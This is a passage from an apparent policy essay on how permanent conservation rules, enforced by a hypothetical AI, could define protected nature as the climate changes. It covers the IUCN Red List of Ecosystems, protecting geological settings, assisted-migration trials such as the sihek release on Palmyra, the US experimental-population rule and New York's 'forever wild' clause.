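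On the plain, the same 1°C of warming moves the climate 100 km. The 100-square-kilometre reserve loses its climate completely, and the 10,000-square-kilometre reserve, which is 113 km across, keeps only a strip at its cooler edge. Cutting emissions can therefore save a fixed boundary on steep ground but mostly delays its failure on flat ground.

The world is currently on a path between the best and worst of these. In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that countries' climate pledges would lead to 2.6°C of warming this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reported its estimate for current policies as 2.8°C by 2100. Both figures are fairly close to the outcome of RCP4.5. Allen and colleagues left out RCP8.5, partly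 because it would take a fivefold increase in coal burning by 2100. The most extreme results for protected areas, such as the eight-year residence time in Europe, come from RCP8.5 or similar paths and now look unlikely.

Emissions also affect whether managers will have an existing example of what a reserve is becoming. *Future scenarios for British biodiversity under climate and land-use change* (2026) compares where present climates will disappear in Britain with where new ones will appear. With low emissions, these are mostly different places, so a site that loses its climate often gets one that already exists somewhere else. An enforcing AI could study that place to learn what healthy change looks like. With very high emissions, 88% of the disappearing climates for plants, and 67% of those for butterflies, give way to climates with no present counterpart. But the disappearing climates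 for birds usually give way to ones that already exist, even at that level of emissions.

Land that has become unsuitable for its old vegetation could become suitable again if temperatures later fall. The Environment Programme now considers a temporary breach of the 1.5°C limit inevitable, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). In Allen and colleagues' lowest path, some land becomes suited to its present biome again after 2080. A fixed boundary would keep such land free for the firs, whereas a rule that released a reserve as soon as it lost its climate, or moved the boundary to follow that climate, could open the old site to builders a century or two before the firs could grow there again.

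## Risk assessments: defining an ecosystem by its collapse or its physical setting

A reserve's original climate can disappear decades before its forest does, so an enforcing AI needs a way to tell when the forest is gone. The most developed method for this is the Red List of Ecosystems, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) adopted as a global standard in 2014. Assessors use it to estimate how close an ecosystem type is to collapse, much as the older Red List of species ranks animals and plants by their risk of extinction. A definition based on collapse would turn these estimates into a rule. A definition based on physical setting would not require deciding whether the ecosystem has collapsed, because it protects the ground regardless of what grows there.

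### Describing an ecosystem type

Assessors begin with a written description of the ecosystem type. *Guidelines for the application of IUCN Red List of Ecosystems* (Keith, Ferrer-Paris and colleagues, 2024) requires it to cover the type's characteristic species, its physical environment, the processes that connect the two, and its mapped distribution. Assessors also draw a simple diagram of how the ecosystem works and what threatens it, and describe what would remain after it collapsed.

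The species part covers only the "characteristic native biota". *Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems* (Keith, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013), which set out the theory behind the method, includes two kinds of species under this term. Some help to identify the ecosystem because they are more common there than in others. Others keep it working, such as the corals that build a reef or the trees that shade a forest floor. Uncommon species that contribute little don't count. On the invented mountain, fir and beech would qualify on both grounds. Assessors would probably leave out the owl unless it lived in no other kind of forest, so drafters would still have to name it separately.

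Assessors in different countries also need a shared classification of ecosystem types. IUCN's Global Ecosystem Typology provides one with six levels. The upper three levels group ecosystems by how they function, first into realms such as land or sea, then into biomes, then into "functional groups" that share the same main ecological drivers. The lower three divide each functional group by the species its ecosystems contain, down to the units that national agencies map.

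A beech wood that became an oak wood would probably stay in the functional group of deciduous temperate forests but change type at the lower levels. Keith and colleagues allow assessments only at the lower three levels, partly because broad units hide losses. If assessors combine several related forests, some safe and some Critically Endangered, the combined unit may be rated only Vulnerable.

### From a collapse value to a risk category

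IUCN's *Glossary* defines collapse as a transformation of identity in which an ecosystem loses its defining features and a different type replaces it. Many of the old species may survive in the new ecosystem. To make collapse measurable, assessors choose one or more indicators and estimate, usually as a range, the value of each at which the original type would be gone.

The Aral Sea in Central Asia shows how much a judgment of collapse can depend on the indicator used. After 1960, the sea shrank and became much saltier because irrigation took so much water from its two rivers. In their 2013 paper, Keith and colleagues put the collapse between 1976 and 1989, when most of the sea's animals and plants disappeared. The number of fish species fell from 20 to between 4 and 10. Over those years, the sea still had between 59% and 83% of its original surface area. An AI that only tracked the shoreline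 by satellite would still have reported a large lake after the ecosystem had collapsed.

Assessors then apply five criteria. Criterion A measures how much of its area the type has lost, and criterion B asks whether the remaining area is so small that one fire or flood could destroy it. Criteria C and D cover damage to the physical environment and to living processes. Criterion E uses a computer model to estimate the probability of collapse. The main thresholds in the current guidelines are:

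| Criterion and measure | Critically Endangered | Endangered | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: area lost in a 50-year period | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| A: area lost since 1750 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| B: area of a polygon around all occurrences, at most | 2,000 km² | 20,000 km² | 50,000 km² |
| B: occupied squares of 10 × 10 km, at most | 2 | 20 | 50 |
| C and D: severity over at least 80% of the type's area, in a 50-year period | 80% | 50% | 30% |
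| C and D: severity over at least 90% of the type's area, since 1750 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| E: modelled probability of collapse | 50% within 50 years | 20% within 50 years | 10% within 100 years |

The 50-year period can lie in the past, in the future or across both. A listing under criterion B requires more than a small area, because some ecosystems have survived in small areas for a very long time. Assessors also need evidence of a continuing decline, of a threat likely to cause one within 20 years, or of so few separate locations that a single event could do great harm. Under criteria C and D, more severe damage to a smaller part of the area can also lead to a listing. The type's overall category is the worst it receives under any criterion. Assessors may call a type Collapsed only when they are at least 99% certain, and otherwise it stays Critically Endangered.

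Severity in criteria C and D means the share of the distance to collapse that the ecosystem has already covered:

Relative severity = (starting value − present value) / (starting value − collapse value)

Suppose fir and beech made up 80% of the mountain's canopy in 2030 and 50% some decades later, with collapse set at 20%. The loss is 30 points out of a possible 60, so the severity is 50% and the forest is Endangered. If the drafters had set collapse at zero, the same loss would be 30 points out of 80, or 37.5%, and the forest would only be Vulnerable.

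As with species turnover, forecasts depend on how assessors extend a trend. A forest of 1,000 square kilometres would shrink to about 364 in 50 years if it lost 2% of its remaining area each year, but would disappear if it lost 2% of its original area each year. Keith and colleagues advise assessors to try at least two plausible trends and report the resulting range of categories.

The 50-year window is a problem for a long-lived rule because it moves forward with each assessment. A forest type that loses 6% of its remaining area every decade loses about 27% in any 50-year period, so it never reaches the 30% loss needed for Vulnerable. After 300 years, only about 16% of it is left. The comparison with 1750 detects this decline, but slowly. If the forest was intact at the start, it becomes Vulnerable after about 112 years and Endangered after about 195.

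IUCN chose 1750 as a rough date for the start of industrialisation, so the baseline leaves out earlier changes. In the lowlands of Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, the baseline would be a forest that grew after the ninth century on land that people had cleared for fields and settlements.

### Mountain ash forest in Australia

Mountain ash is the tallest flowering plant in the world. According to Charles Sturt University's *It’s not just Victoria’s iconic mountain ash trees at risk*, its forests in the Central Highlands of Victoria cover 140,000 hectares, 44% of the remaining mountain ash forest, and researchers have 40 years of detailed data on them. Possums, gliders and birds shelter in hollows in the old trees. One of these animals, Leadbeater's possum, lives almost nowhere else.

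In 2015 Emma Burns and colleagues published a Red List assessment of these forests. They considered the ecosystem collapsed if any one of three things happened:

- The climate became unsuitable across the whole of the forest's present area.
- The number of trees with hollows fell below one per hectare, averaged over the whole forest.
- Less than 1% of the forest was still old growth.

The figure of one tree per hectare has a biological basis, because animals that live in hollows are rare or absent below that density. The 1% figure for old growth looks more like a convenient round number. A newsletter article from the Victorian National Parks Association, a campaign group, reports that old growth has fallen from an estimated 30–60% of the forest to 1.16%, which is already very close to the collapse threshold (VNPA 2019). The relative severity is therefore over 99% across the historical range.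 Severity that high across the whole forest is enough to rate it Critically Endangered.

For criterion E, the researchers simulated the number of hollow-bearing trees. Wood Review's *Mountain Ash Forest* reports that across 39 scenarios, the chance of collapse by 2067 ranged from 92% to 99.99%, above the 50% needed for Critically Endangered. The main causes were clearfell logging and bushfires, according to *New research predicts collapse of mountain ash ecosystem* by TERN, the research network that supplied much of the monitoring data. The assessment rated the ecosystem Critically Endangered overall.

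The verdict does not depend heavily on the exact collapse threshold. In the simulations, the threshold would have had to drop from one hollow-bearing tree per hectare to 0.7 to change the outcome. Lindenmayer, Taylor and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion in *The case for listing Mountain Ash forests in the Central Highlands*. They found that the forest met four of the six criteria in Australia's national environmental law and should be listed as Endangered or Critically Endangered. This support is only partly independent, since Lindenmayer also worked on the 2015 assessment and both studies draw on the same long-term monitoring.

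The collapsed ecosystem in this example would still be a mountain ash forest, but with smaller trees and few of the animals that need hollows. A collapse definition can detect this change, which simpler definitions, such as a boundary or a list containing only the dominant tree, would miss.

It also shows why drafters should be careful about what happens after a collapse. Hollows take well over a century to form. Severe fires in 1939 burned much of the forest, and the trees that grew back will be about 128 years old in 2067. If fires spare them, they should produce many new hollows over the following century, so the predicted collapse could turn out to be long but temporary. The Victorian government stopped commercial logging in its native forests in 2024, but a rule that ended protection at the moment of collapse could let logging resume just as the forest began to recover. Any possum species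 that died out in the meantime would still be missing from the recovered forest.

### Objections to the method

In *Challenging the Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems* (2015), Boitani, Mace and Rondinini objected that ecologists had no consistent way to classify ecosystems, that collapse is unlike extinction, and that the thresholds had a weak scientific basis. Georgina Mace had helped to design the criteria for the Red List of species, on which the new list was modelled.

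The typology has since addressed part of the objection about classification by giving all assessors the same functional groups to refer to, but Keith and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring countries' finer classes and maps often don't match. Reclassification alone can also change a risk category. If specialists split one Vulnerable forest type into two, one of the new types may be Critically Endangered although the forest itself hasn't changed. Under the guidelines, assessors should therefore recalculate old assessments with the new classes to separate real changes from changes in method. A machine with a complete archive could do this well, but over three centuries it would have to repeat the work many times, and each new classification would change what the rule protected.

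The critics make a strong point that a species is extinct when its last member dies, while no comparable event marks the end of an ecosystem. In 2013, Keith and colleagues had already argued that extinction is less clear-cut than it seems, since a few individuals may escape detection and a species can also disappear by interbreeding with another. They represented collapse as a range of values to allow for its greater uncertainty. This makes extinction and collapse more alike, but someone still has to choose the threshold for collapse, such as one hollow-bearing tree per hectare. Biologists may be unsure whether a species has reached zero, but they don't have to choose zero as the threshold for extinction.

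The designers largely concede the objection about thresholds. Theory supports the idea that greater losses mean greater risk, but Keith and colleagues say it offers little guidance on the exact percentages. They spaced the thresholds fairly evenly to spread ecosystems usefully among the categories, and matched them to the thresholds in the species list. This is reasonable for ranking a forest that has lost 49% of its area just below one that has lost 51%, but harder to defend in a rule that permits logging in the first forest and bans it in the second. The method doesn't depend on the irreversible thresholds that ecologists dispute, however, because a collapse can be gradual and, at least in theory, reversible.

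David Keith and colleagues also replied in 2015 that people should judge the list by whether it improves conservation and whether it works better than the alternatives. There is some evidence that it helps conservation. Norway gave coastal heathland a legal designation because it was threatened and the country had a large share of the world's total. The designation required the state to draw up an action plan, but officials still had to decide what the plan should contain. The guidelines warn that the risk categories are not designed to set priorities by themselves, which is how a permanent rule would use them if it treated them as automatic triggers.

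### When one ecosystem turns into another

The Red List method treats succession, the sequence from herbs to trees that Clements described, as natural variation if the changes are reversible or form a repeating cycle. A burnt fir forest that is growing back has therefore not collapsed. If oaks permanently replace the firs, the fir forest has collapsed, even if every step of the change looked like ordinary succession.

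An ecosystem's risk category doesn't depend on what caused its decline. Keith and colleagues consider it more important to measure a decline than to attribute it to climate change. They accept a rise in temperature as evidence of damage only if assessors can show how it would cause a collapse, as extreme sea temperatures do for coral. This is a useful safeguard, because an enforcing AI could otherwise declare a forest collapsed as soon as its usual climate had shifted outside the reserve.

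A return to forest can count as a loss. People created Norway's coastal heathland by clearing trees and kept it open by burning and grazing for several thousand years. Trees and shrubs came back as these practices declined after about 1900. Planted foreign conifers have contributed to this regrowth, and a warmer climate probably soon will too. Norwegian assessors listed the heathland as Endangered. An enforcing AI would have to keep the heath open under a collapse definition but let native trees take over under a process definition.

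Protecting every ecosystem type from collapse can also create conflicts between types. In Moreton Bay, Australia, rising seas have pushed mangroves inland, where they are replacing saltmarsh, which is also a natural ecosystem. If the rule protects both, the AI has to either accept the loss of saltmarsh or remove the mangroves, and the Red List criteria contain no method for choosing.

How soon an ecosystem type collapses depends on how fast another replaces it. Norway's snow beds are mountain hollows where snow lies late into the growing season and specialised plants grow. Assessors expected about 2.3°C of warming over 50 years, which could eventually allow the treeline to climb about 375 metres. About 83% of the present mountain area would then be warm enough for forest. If trees occupied all of it within the 50 years, the snow beds would be Critically Endangered. But trees follow warming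 slowly. In parts of Sweden, the treeline climbed only 75 metres in 30 years while the temperature rose by 1°C. A rise of 50 metres would remove 26% of Norway's snow beds, and a rise of 100 metres would remove 40%. After allowing for other changes, including new snow beds higher up, the assessors estimated a loss of just under 30% and classed the snow beds as Near Threatened. If they had assumed a slightly higher treeline, the category would have been Vulnerable.

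The result also depends on the size of the area assessed. If new fir and beech forest has formed uphill as fast as the old forest disappeared from the invented reserve, an AI responsible for the reserve alone would report a local collapse, while one responsible for the whole mountain range would report that the forest type was safe.

A rule that names only fir and beech forest may not protect the oak wood that remains. Assessors can treat an ecosystem that has replaced a collapsed one as a new type and assess its risk too. Keith and colleagues warn against doing this too early, because relabelling a damaged forest as a new type can make it look much safer than it is. A permanent rule would therefore need someone with the authority to add new types and reject those proposed too early.

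### Protecting the ground instead

Conservationists who favour a physical-setting definition often compare species to actors and the physical setting to a stage. Because species come and go, they argue, a long-term plan should protect the setting. They expect a region with limestone, granite, sand, high ground and low ground to support many species in any climate, even if nobody can predict which ones.

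Anderson and Ferree tested part of this idea in *Conserving the Stage* (2010). They looked for which of 23 physical and climatic variables together best predicted the number of species in each of 14 north-eastern US states and three eastern Canadian provinces. Four variables accounted for about 94% of the differences in species number: the number of geological classes, latitude, the range of elevations, and the amount of calcium-rich bedrock such as limestone.

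The 94% figure makes that result look stronger than it is. The study had only 17 data points, and 23 variables can form 8,855 sets of four, so some sets would fit well by chance. Latitude is also partly a measure of climate. A second test used far more data, with 18,700 recorded locations of 885 rare species. It found that 40% of the species occurred on only one class of geology, while the other 60% occurred on more than one. This is good evidence that geology affects where many rare species live.

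Both tests compared different places in the present. A rule lasting several centuries would rely on a single limestone hill staying rich in species as the climate changes, and neither test followed a hill through such a change. The theory is plausible, since a plant that needs lime will still need it in a warmer climate, but the plant has to reach the next suitable outcrop.

Later tests gave mixed results. *A review of selection-based tests of abiotic surrogates for species representation* (Beier, Sutcliffe and colleagues, 2015) covered 622 tests from 19 study areas. Each test compared sites that planners chose by physical features, in some cases including climate, with the same number of random sites. The chosen sites contained more species in 43% of the tests, and the average improvement was about 8%. For plants, the figures were 55% and 21%. Physical features therefore seem to be a modest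 guide to where plants live and a poor one for many animals.

More detailed maps may do better. Anderson, Clark and Sheldon (2014), in *Estimating climate resilience for conservation across geophysical settings*, divided north-eastern North America into 30 combinations of geology and elevation. Within each, they picked out places with varied terrain and unbroken natural cover, where species would have a better chance of finding a suitable spot nearby. These places included known sites for 75% of the 414 species that conservationists had chosen as targets. However, the method relied on natural cover as well as physical features, and natural cover can be cleared.

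In *The theory behind, and the challenges of, conserving nature's stage in a time of rapid change*, Lawler, Ackerly and colleagues (2015) supported the approach but pointed out that the physical features that matter vary from place to place, and that competitors and predators sometimes shape a community more than those features do. The physical setting also changes, usually slowly, as soils erode, rivers move and rising seas cover coasts. Drafters would therefore still need to say which physical changes count as damage.

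An enforcing AI could apply most of this rule for a very long time. The limestone on the invented mountain will still be there in 2330, and checking it takes no knowledge of firs or owls. The rule could also prevent some ecological disasters. Water is part of the physical setting, so long before most of the Aral Sea's fish disappeared, the AI would have had grounds to stop the irrigation schemes that were draining the sea.

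But the same rule would let a company cut down every hollow-bearing mountain ash in Victoria, as long as the soil stayed in place. On the invented mountain, it would let a plantation of foreign spruce replace every native species. Anderson and Ferree proposed geology as a guide to which land conservationists should protect, and assumed that protection would keep out loggers and builders. Drafters who gave an enforcing AI only the geological part would leave out most of what conservationists mean by protection.

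## Translocation trials and the dispute over assisted migration

A limestone hill that stays in place helps only the plants that can reach it. On the invented mountain, the firs can move uphill only as far as the summit, and the nearest cooler limestone might be 200 km further north, beyond farms and a motorway. People could carry fir seeds and owls there. Ecologists use the terms assisted migration and assisted colonisation for deliberately moving a species outside its known range because of climate change.

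If conservationists release twenty owls in a reserve on that northern hill, the rule in force there determines whether the owls count as rescued natives or invaders. A species-list definition that names the owl wherever it lives protects the birds upon release. A baseline definition tied to a 2030 survey of the hill makes them an alien species, and the enforcing AI may have to trap them. A process definition forbids the release as human interference, but it is less clear how it applies to chicks that hatch later without human help. If the two reserves had different rules, one AI could be breeding owls to send north while the other was trapping them.

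### Arguments for moving species

In *Growing Assisted Migration*, a synthesis for tree nurseries and landowners, Williams and Dumroese (2013) date the first proposal for assisted migration to 1985 but note that the idea gained attention only from 2007. That year, in *A Framework for Debate of Assisted Migration*, McLachlan, Hellmann and Schwartz (2007) warned that the practice puts conservation objectives in conflict and that no scientifically based policy existed for it. They laid out policies ranging from moving species readily to not moving them at all.

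Hoegh-Guldberg, Hughes and colleagues (2008) argued for moving some species in *Assisted Colonization and Rapid Climate Change*. They warned that existing conservation methods might not prevent extinctions if the world warmed by more than 3°C, because people have cleared so much habitat that many species can no longer spread as they once did. They concluded that managers had to "contemplate moving species" to places where they had not lived in recent history. Later field surveys support the concern that species spread too slowly, since the average species has moved uphill much more slowly than its climate.

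Under their framework, managers first ask whether climate change puts a species at serious risk, which requires detailed knowledge of its biology and of the changes in its surroundings. A widespread generalist such as the oak would probably not need further assessment. For a species at high risk, managers ask whether they can move and establish it, and then whether the benefits outweigh the biological and economic costs. If moving it is impossible, they can store seeds or keep animals in captivity.

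The order of moves matters for the owl because it nests in old trunks. Young firs on the northern hill would be useless to it for a century or more, so managers would have to plant the forest long before the owls needed it, using a climate forecast that might turn out to be wrong. Even Chris Thomas, a supporter of the framework, said that efforts to help species adapt would ultimately fail if climate change was severe (University of York, 2008).

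### Arguments against, and the replies

Ricciardi and Simberloff (2009) rejected assisted colonisation as a conservation strategy. When the climate changed in prehistoric times, species moved over much longer periods, which gave them time to evolve with the communities they joined. A translocated species meets prey and competitors that have no experience of it. Ricciardi and Simberloff also doubted that decision frameworks and risk assessments could predict the effects of a translocation.

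The argument about prediction is strong, because introduced species have often surprised ecologists. The argument about evolution also applies to species that spread on their own. The oaks on the invented mountain arrived within a century without human help, and the firs had no time to evolve alongside them either. If fast arrival is the danger, an enforcing AI should monitor both introduced species and those that spread on their own, even though a rule against "introductions" would cover only the former.

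Supporters replied that leaving a species where it is also carries a risk. Dov Sax, Katherine Smith and Andrew Thompson called in 2009 for a more nuanced evaluation that weighed both risks. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues had also limited their proposal to moves within the same broad biogeographic region, where the communities already share many kinds of species, and had explicitly ruled out moves like taking polar bears to Antarctica.

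Some evidence suggests that this limit reduces the risk. Jillian Mueller and Jessica Hellmann examined 468 invasive species in the United States in 2008 and found that only about 15% came from elsewhere on the continent. But those species were just as likely to have severe effects as invaders from overseas, and fish and crustaceans were a particular danger. Nobody knows how many species people have moved within the continent without trouble, so the 15% figure can't be used to estimate the chance that any one moved species becomes invasive.

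Distance alone is a poor guide to the risk of a translocation. In the 1960s people took red squirrels across the sea from the Canadian mainland to Newfoundland. A rule that allowed any release within 500 km would have permitted the move, but the island's animals had lived without squirrels for thousands of years. The squirrels eat the conifer seeds that the island's crossbill, a finch, depends on, and biologists consider them a major cause of the bird's decline.

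Hunter (2007), in *Climate Change and Moving Species*, suggested treating the acceptability of a translocation as a matter of degree that depends on the species, the destination site, and the project's cost, feasibility and social effects. This approach fits the Newfoundland case better than a distance limit does, but it includes no rule an enforcing AI could use to combine its ratings of species, site and project.

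Part of the disagreement is about the area over which gains and losses are counted. A programme might move 100 species, 40 of which would otherwise die out. If half of all the releases succeed, about 20 of those 40 survive. If one of the 50 new populations then turns invasive and wipes out three native species, the programme still saves 17 more species than it destroys. An AI responsible for the whole continent could approve it on that basis, while one responsible only for the reserve with the invader would record three extinctions and no benefit. Critics can fairly add that nobody knows the rate of invasion well enough to do this calculation in advance.

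### What happened to the species people moved

Stephen Willis and colleagues ran one of the first deliberate tests of assisted migration, with two common British butterflies, the marbled white and the small skipper. They used climate models to find suitable places in northern England that the butterflies hadn't reached. In 1999 and 2000 they released the butterflies there, about 65 and 35 km beyond the northern edges of their ranges. In 2009 they reported that both populations had grown and spread.

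Climate models had predicted the movements of Europe's birds rather poorly, so this result is informative. It suggests that the models can sometimes identify a suitable place even if the species cannot reach it. But two releases can't show how often such models are wrong, and both butterflies were already expanding northwards. A rare insect that depends on one plant would be a harder test.

The rare western swamp tortoise lives in a few wetlands near Perth, Australia, which are drying out as winter rain declines. In 2016 researchers released 24 captive-bred juveniles in wetlands several hundred kilometres further south. The first concern was whether a cold-blooded animal could grow in the cooler, wetter climate, and a 2020 report on the trials found that juveniles could. But females need a decade or more to mature, so the trials couldn't yet show whether the tortoises would breed.

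Trees take even longer to test. Sierra McLane and Sally Aitken sowed seeds of whitebark pine, a threatened tree of the North American mountains, at eight sites in western Canada, some as much as 800 km north-west of its range. Seeds germinated at every site. But the pine usually takes several decades to bear cones, and it relies mostly on one bird, Clark's nutcracker, to spread its seeds. Without nutcrackers, a planted stand might live for centuries without becoming a population that can spread. If germination is again the test, a failing release could look like a success for longer than most agencies keep a programme running.

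Volunteers have moved one threatened tree without waiting for trials. According to *The Debate about Assisted Migration*, fewer than 1,000 Florida torreyas, conifers native to Florida and Georgia, remained in the wild when a group called the Torreya Guardians began growing the species elsewhere. Williams and Dumroese report that the group's trees have grown on private land in five southern states since 2008. A fungal disease has caused much of the damage in Florida, so moving the tree may help it escape disease as well as heat. However, infected plants could carry the fungus with them.

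The group's supporters argue that the torreya retreated to Florida during the last ice age and never spread back north. If they are right, the plantings return it to its old range, and it would count as native in North Carolina under a rule with a long enough baseline. It would still count as alien under a rule based on a botanist's map from 1900. Pollen evidence can't easily settle the question, because torreya pollen is hard to distinguish from that of related trees.

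An invasive predator, not climate change, prompted the best-documented recent move of an animal. Brown tree snakes, which people had accidentally brought to Guam, wiped out the island's wild population of the sihek, a kingfisher. Smithsonian Magazine's *Biologists Rejoice as Extremely Rare Guam Kingfishers Lay Their First Wild Eggs* reports that conservationists captured 28 birds for breeding before the wild population disappeared. In September 2024 they released nine captive-bred birds on Palmyra Atoll, about 5,800 km east of Guam.

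All nine survived their first months. The Nature Conservancy, one of the partners, reported that four pairs had set up territories and built nests, and that three had laid eggs. Smithsonian Magazine's *Four Rare Guam Kingfisher Chicks Hatch at Virginia Facility* reports that none of those eggs hatched, and quotes a member of the programme as saying that similar releases usually lose about half their birds. The survival rate is impressive for such a small group, but the birds must also raise young to establish a population. The releases have continued, and Z100 Portland's *Rare Oregon Zoo Bird Headed For Wild Release* (2026) reported in November that another sihek was on its way to the atoll.

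The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Extinct in the Wild Sihek Released on Palmyra Atoll* (2024) gives the programme's eventual aim as returning the sihek to Guam. Palmyra is therefore a temporary home, but the birds could be there for a century if nobody finds a way to remove Guam's snakes. By then, descendants of the nine birds might have lived on the atoll for thirty generations.

Conservationists have moved many more species within their old ranges, or just outside them, for reasons other than climate. In 2021 Ben Novak, Ryan Phelan and Michele Weber reviewed more than a century of conservation moves in the United States, covering over 1,000 kinds of animals and plants. They found one case in which a move had reduced biodiversity. All three worked for Revive & Restore, an organisation that promotes genetic methods in conservation, and harm that nobody monitored wouldn't appear in their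 records. Even if they missed most of the bad cases, the rate would be low. But most of those moves put species back in familiar communities, so the rate is weaker evidence about the risks of assisted migration, which has been rare, especially for animals.

### The American rule on historical range

The US Congress amended the Endangered Species Act in 1982 so that the Fish and Wildlife Service could release protected species as "experimental populations" under more flexible rules. The Service's 1984 regulations generally confined such releases to a species' probable historical range, with an exception only for the "extreme case" in which the species' main habitat had been "unsuitably and irreversibly altered or destroyed".

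The Service used that exception for the Guam rail, a flightless bird the Service released on the island of Rota starting in 1989, and later for the sihek. The old rule could allow a move of 5,800 km, but only once the species had almost nothing left in its native range. By then it might have lost much of its genetic diversity or grown used to captivity.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Designation of Experimental Populations* (2023) removed the restriction. The Service explained that it hadn't anticipated climate change in 1984. It gave the example of the Key deer, which lives on low islands off Florida. If the sea rises by more than about 0.9 metres, moving the deer off the islands would be one of the few options left. The Service may now release a species into any suitable habitat outside its current range. It must still find that the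 release will help conserve the species, and for a release outside the historical range it must consider possible harm to the ecosystem there.

The Service received just under 570 public comments on the proposal. Of these, 253 were nearly identical messages of support, and more than 50 were identical messages of opposition. These counts reflect who organised a letter campaign, so they don't measure public opinion as a survey would. Better evidence comes from British Columbia, where Guillaume Peterson St-Laurent and colleagues surveyed the public about replanting forests. People were more willing to accept moving trees within their natural range than beyond it.

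Some commenters objected that a released species could become invasive. The Service thought this unlikely because endangered species seldom have the traits of invaders, but it responded by adding the duty to consider harm. The reasoning about traits is only partly reassuring, because a species can be rare on account of one predator or disease in its native range, as the sihek was, and thrive where that threat is absent.

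Others complained that the new criteria were vague because the rule doesn't state how badly a habitat must deteriorate before the Service can act. The Service answered that any definition might leave out a case it hadn't foreseen. Leaving the threshold undefined is reasonable for an agency with scientists and a public comment process, and the experience with the 1984 wording supports that choice. An AI enforcing the rule would have to decide for itself how much deterioration is enough, so a rule about ranges would in effect delegate that judgment to the AI.

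The legal status of a released animal also depends on where it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Experimental Populations Under the Endangered Species Act* explains that the government must classify each experimental population as essential or nonessential to the species' continued existence. That classification and the animal's location determine how much consideration other federal agencies must give it.

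| The released animal | How federal agencies must treat it when they plan a project |
|---|---|
| Belongs to an essential population | As a threatened species, with full consultation |
| Belongs to a nonessential population, and is in a national park or wildlife refuge | As a threatened species, with full consultation |
| Belongs to a nonessential population, and is anywhere else | As a species merely proposed for listing, with a less formal process |
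| Is temporarily in an area that a natural population also uses | As part of the natural population |

A sihek could therefore lose protection by flying across a refuge boundary. The last row follows from the Act's requirement that experimental populations be geographically separate from natural ones. That rule makes the tool unsuitable for the simplest form of assisted migration, in which managers plant firs just above the existing forest so that the new stand can merge with it. The Service said that other permits and agreements would fit such cases better.

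The revision has so far survived a change of government. In August 2026, eCFR's *§ 17.81 Listing*, part of an unofficial but continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, showed no amendments to the rule since July 2023. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Department of the Interior Regulatory Plan* (2026) listed five other Endangered Species Act rules for revision, but not this one. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026) reported that two of the planned revisions became final in July 2026. One ended the automatic protections for newly listed threatened species. This should not affect experimental populations, because the Service writes separate protections for each one.

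The regulation doesn't cover every protected species. When the Service proposed the change, JD Supra pointed out that the National Marine Fisheries Service has its own regulations, updated in 2016, for the marine species it manages. Salmon and kingfishers can therefore fall under different rules on the same question.

### Origin, destination and who decides

The IUCN's 2013 guidelines on translocations are the most widely used international standard. They distinguish a reintroduction, which returns a species to its indigenous range, from a conservation introduction, which takes it outside that range. A conservation introduction is either assisted colonisation, which aims to save the species itself, or ecological replacement, in which a substitute takes over the role of an extinct species. The guidelines advise against an introduction unless managers can reliably establish that its risk is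 low.

The American regulation is more permissive because it only requires the Service to consider possible harm. The Service says it follows the IUCN guidelines in practice, but it refused to name them in the regulation because the best guidance may change. This keeps the rule from going out of date, but an AI that read only the regulation could approve a release that would not be allowed under the guidelines. Drafters could instead write the burden of proof into the rule and leave the methods for assessing risk open to revision.

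They would also have to define where a species comes from. The Service itself conceded that there may be "no single reference point" for historical range, because ranges keep changing. They would therefore need to set a date or a period, and to specify whether inferred ranges like the torreya's count. Naming the species may not be enough either. Elkhorn coral is native to Florida, but the elkhorn corals that scientists planted off Miami in 2025 were bred from Floridian and Honduran parents in the hope that they would tolerate more heat.

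For the destination, describing what the newcomers must not displace matters more than listing acceptable species. A release in a farmed valley puts fewer native species at risk than one on a small island with a finch found nowhere else. The American rule lets the Service isolate, contain or remove an experimental population, and requires periodic reviews of whether the release has worked. A permanent rule would need both provisions, with the criteria for removal set before the release, because removal soon becomes impractical as a species spreads. It should also specify whether protection ends when the original home becomes safe again. Otherwise, sihek that had bred on Palmyra for thirty generations could lose protection and be treated as intruders once Guam was free of snakes.

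Under the American rule, a federal agency makes the decision. It must consult states, tribes and affected landowners and seek their agreement as far as practicable, but none of them has a veto. The Torreya Guardians, who are volunteers, did not have to follow this process to plant trees on private land. An enforcing AI told to prevent a listed species from dying out might start moving the species itself, so drafters should state whether it may propose, approve or carry out a release. If they require consent from the authorities at both the source and the destination, the northern reserve's authority can keep out a harmful newcomer but can also refuse to take the last owls.

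## Laws in force: what happened when protected nature changed

A rule about releasing owls will eventually meet a case its drafters didn't foresee. Most conservation laws now in force already have, and legislators wrote several of them before climate change was a public concern. Officials and judges had to apply the old wording anyway, and their decisions are the closest thing to a long-term test of the seven definitions.

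### "Forever wild" in New York

The longest of these tests is in New York. According to Rivera (2021), the majority opinion of the state's highest court in *Protect the Adirondacks! Inc. v New York State Dept. of Envtl. Conservation*, the legislature created a Forest Preserve in the Adirondack and Catskill mountains in 1885 and ordered that it "shall be forever kept as wild forest lands". Two years later it let an official sell land and timber along the edges, and in 1893 it gave the Forest Commission much wider powers to sell timber and build roads. In 1894 a convention put the 1885 wording, almost unchanged, into the state constitution and added a ban on selling, removing or destroying the timber. Only a public vote can change the clause, which is still in force.

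New York's "forever wild" clause combines a boundary definition with a process definition. It covers the state's land in the preserve, including land the state acquires later, and does not specify a species or a year. Oaks could replace every spruce in the Adirondacks without breaching it. Most court cases about the clause have concerned proposed construction.

In 1930 the court blocked a bobsleigh run planned for the 1932 Winter Olympics, because the constitution forbade cutting trees "to any substantial extent for any purpose". In 2021 the court applied that decision to snowmobile trails and ruled against the state by four votes to two.

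| | Bobsleigh run (1930) | Snowmobile trails (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 km | 43 km |
| Trees at least 7.6 cm (3 inches) thick | 2,500 | 6,184 |
| Such trees per km | about 1,240 | about 140 |
| Land cleared | 1.8 hectares | about 11 hectares |
| Ruling | Forbidden | Forbidden |

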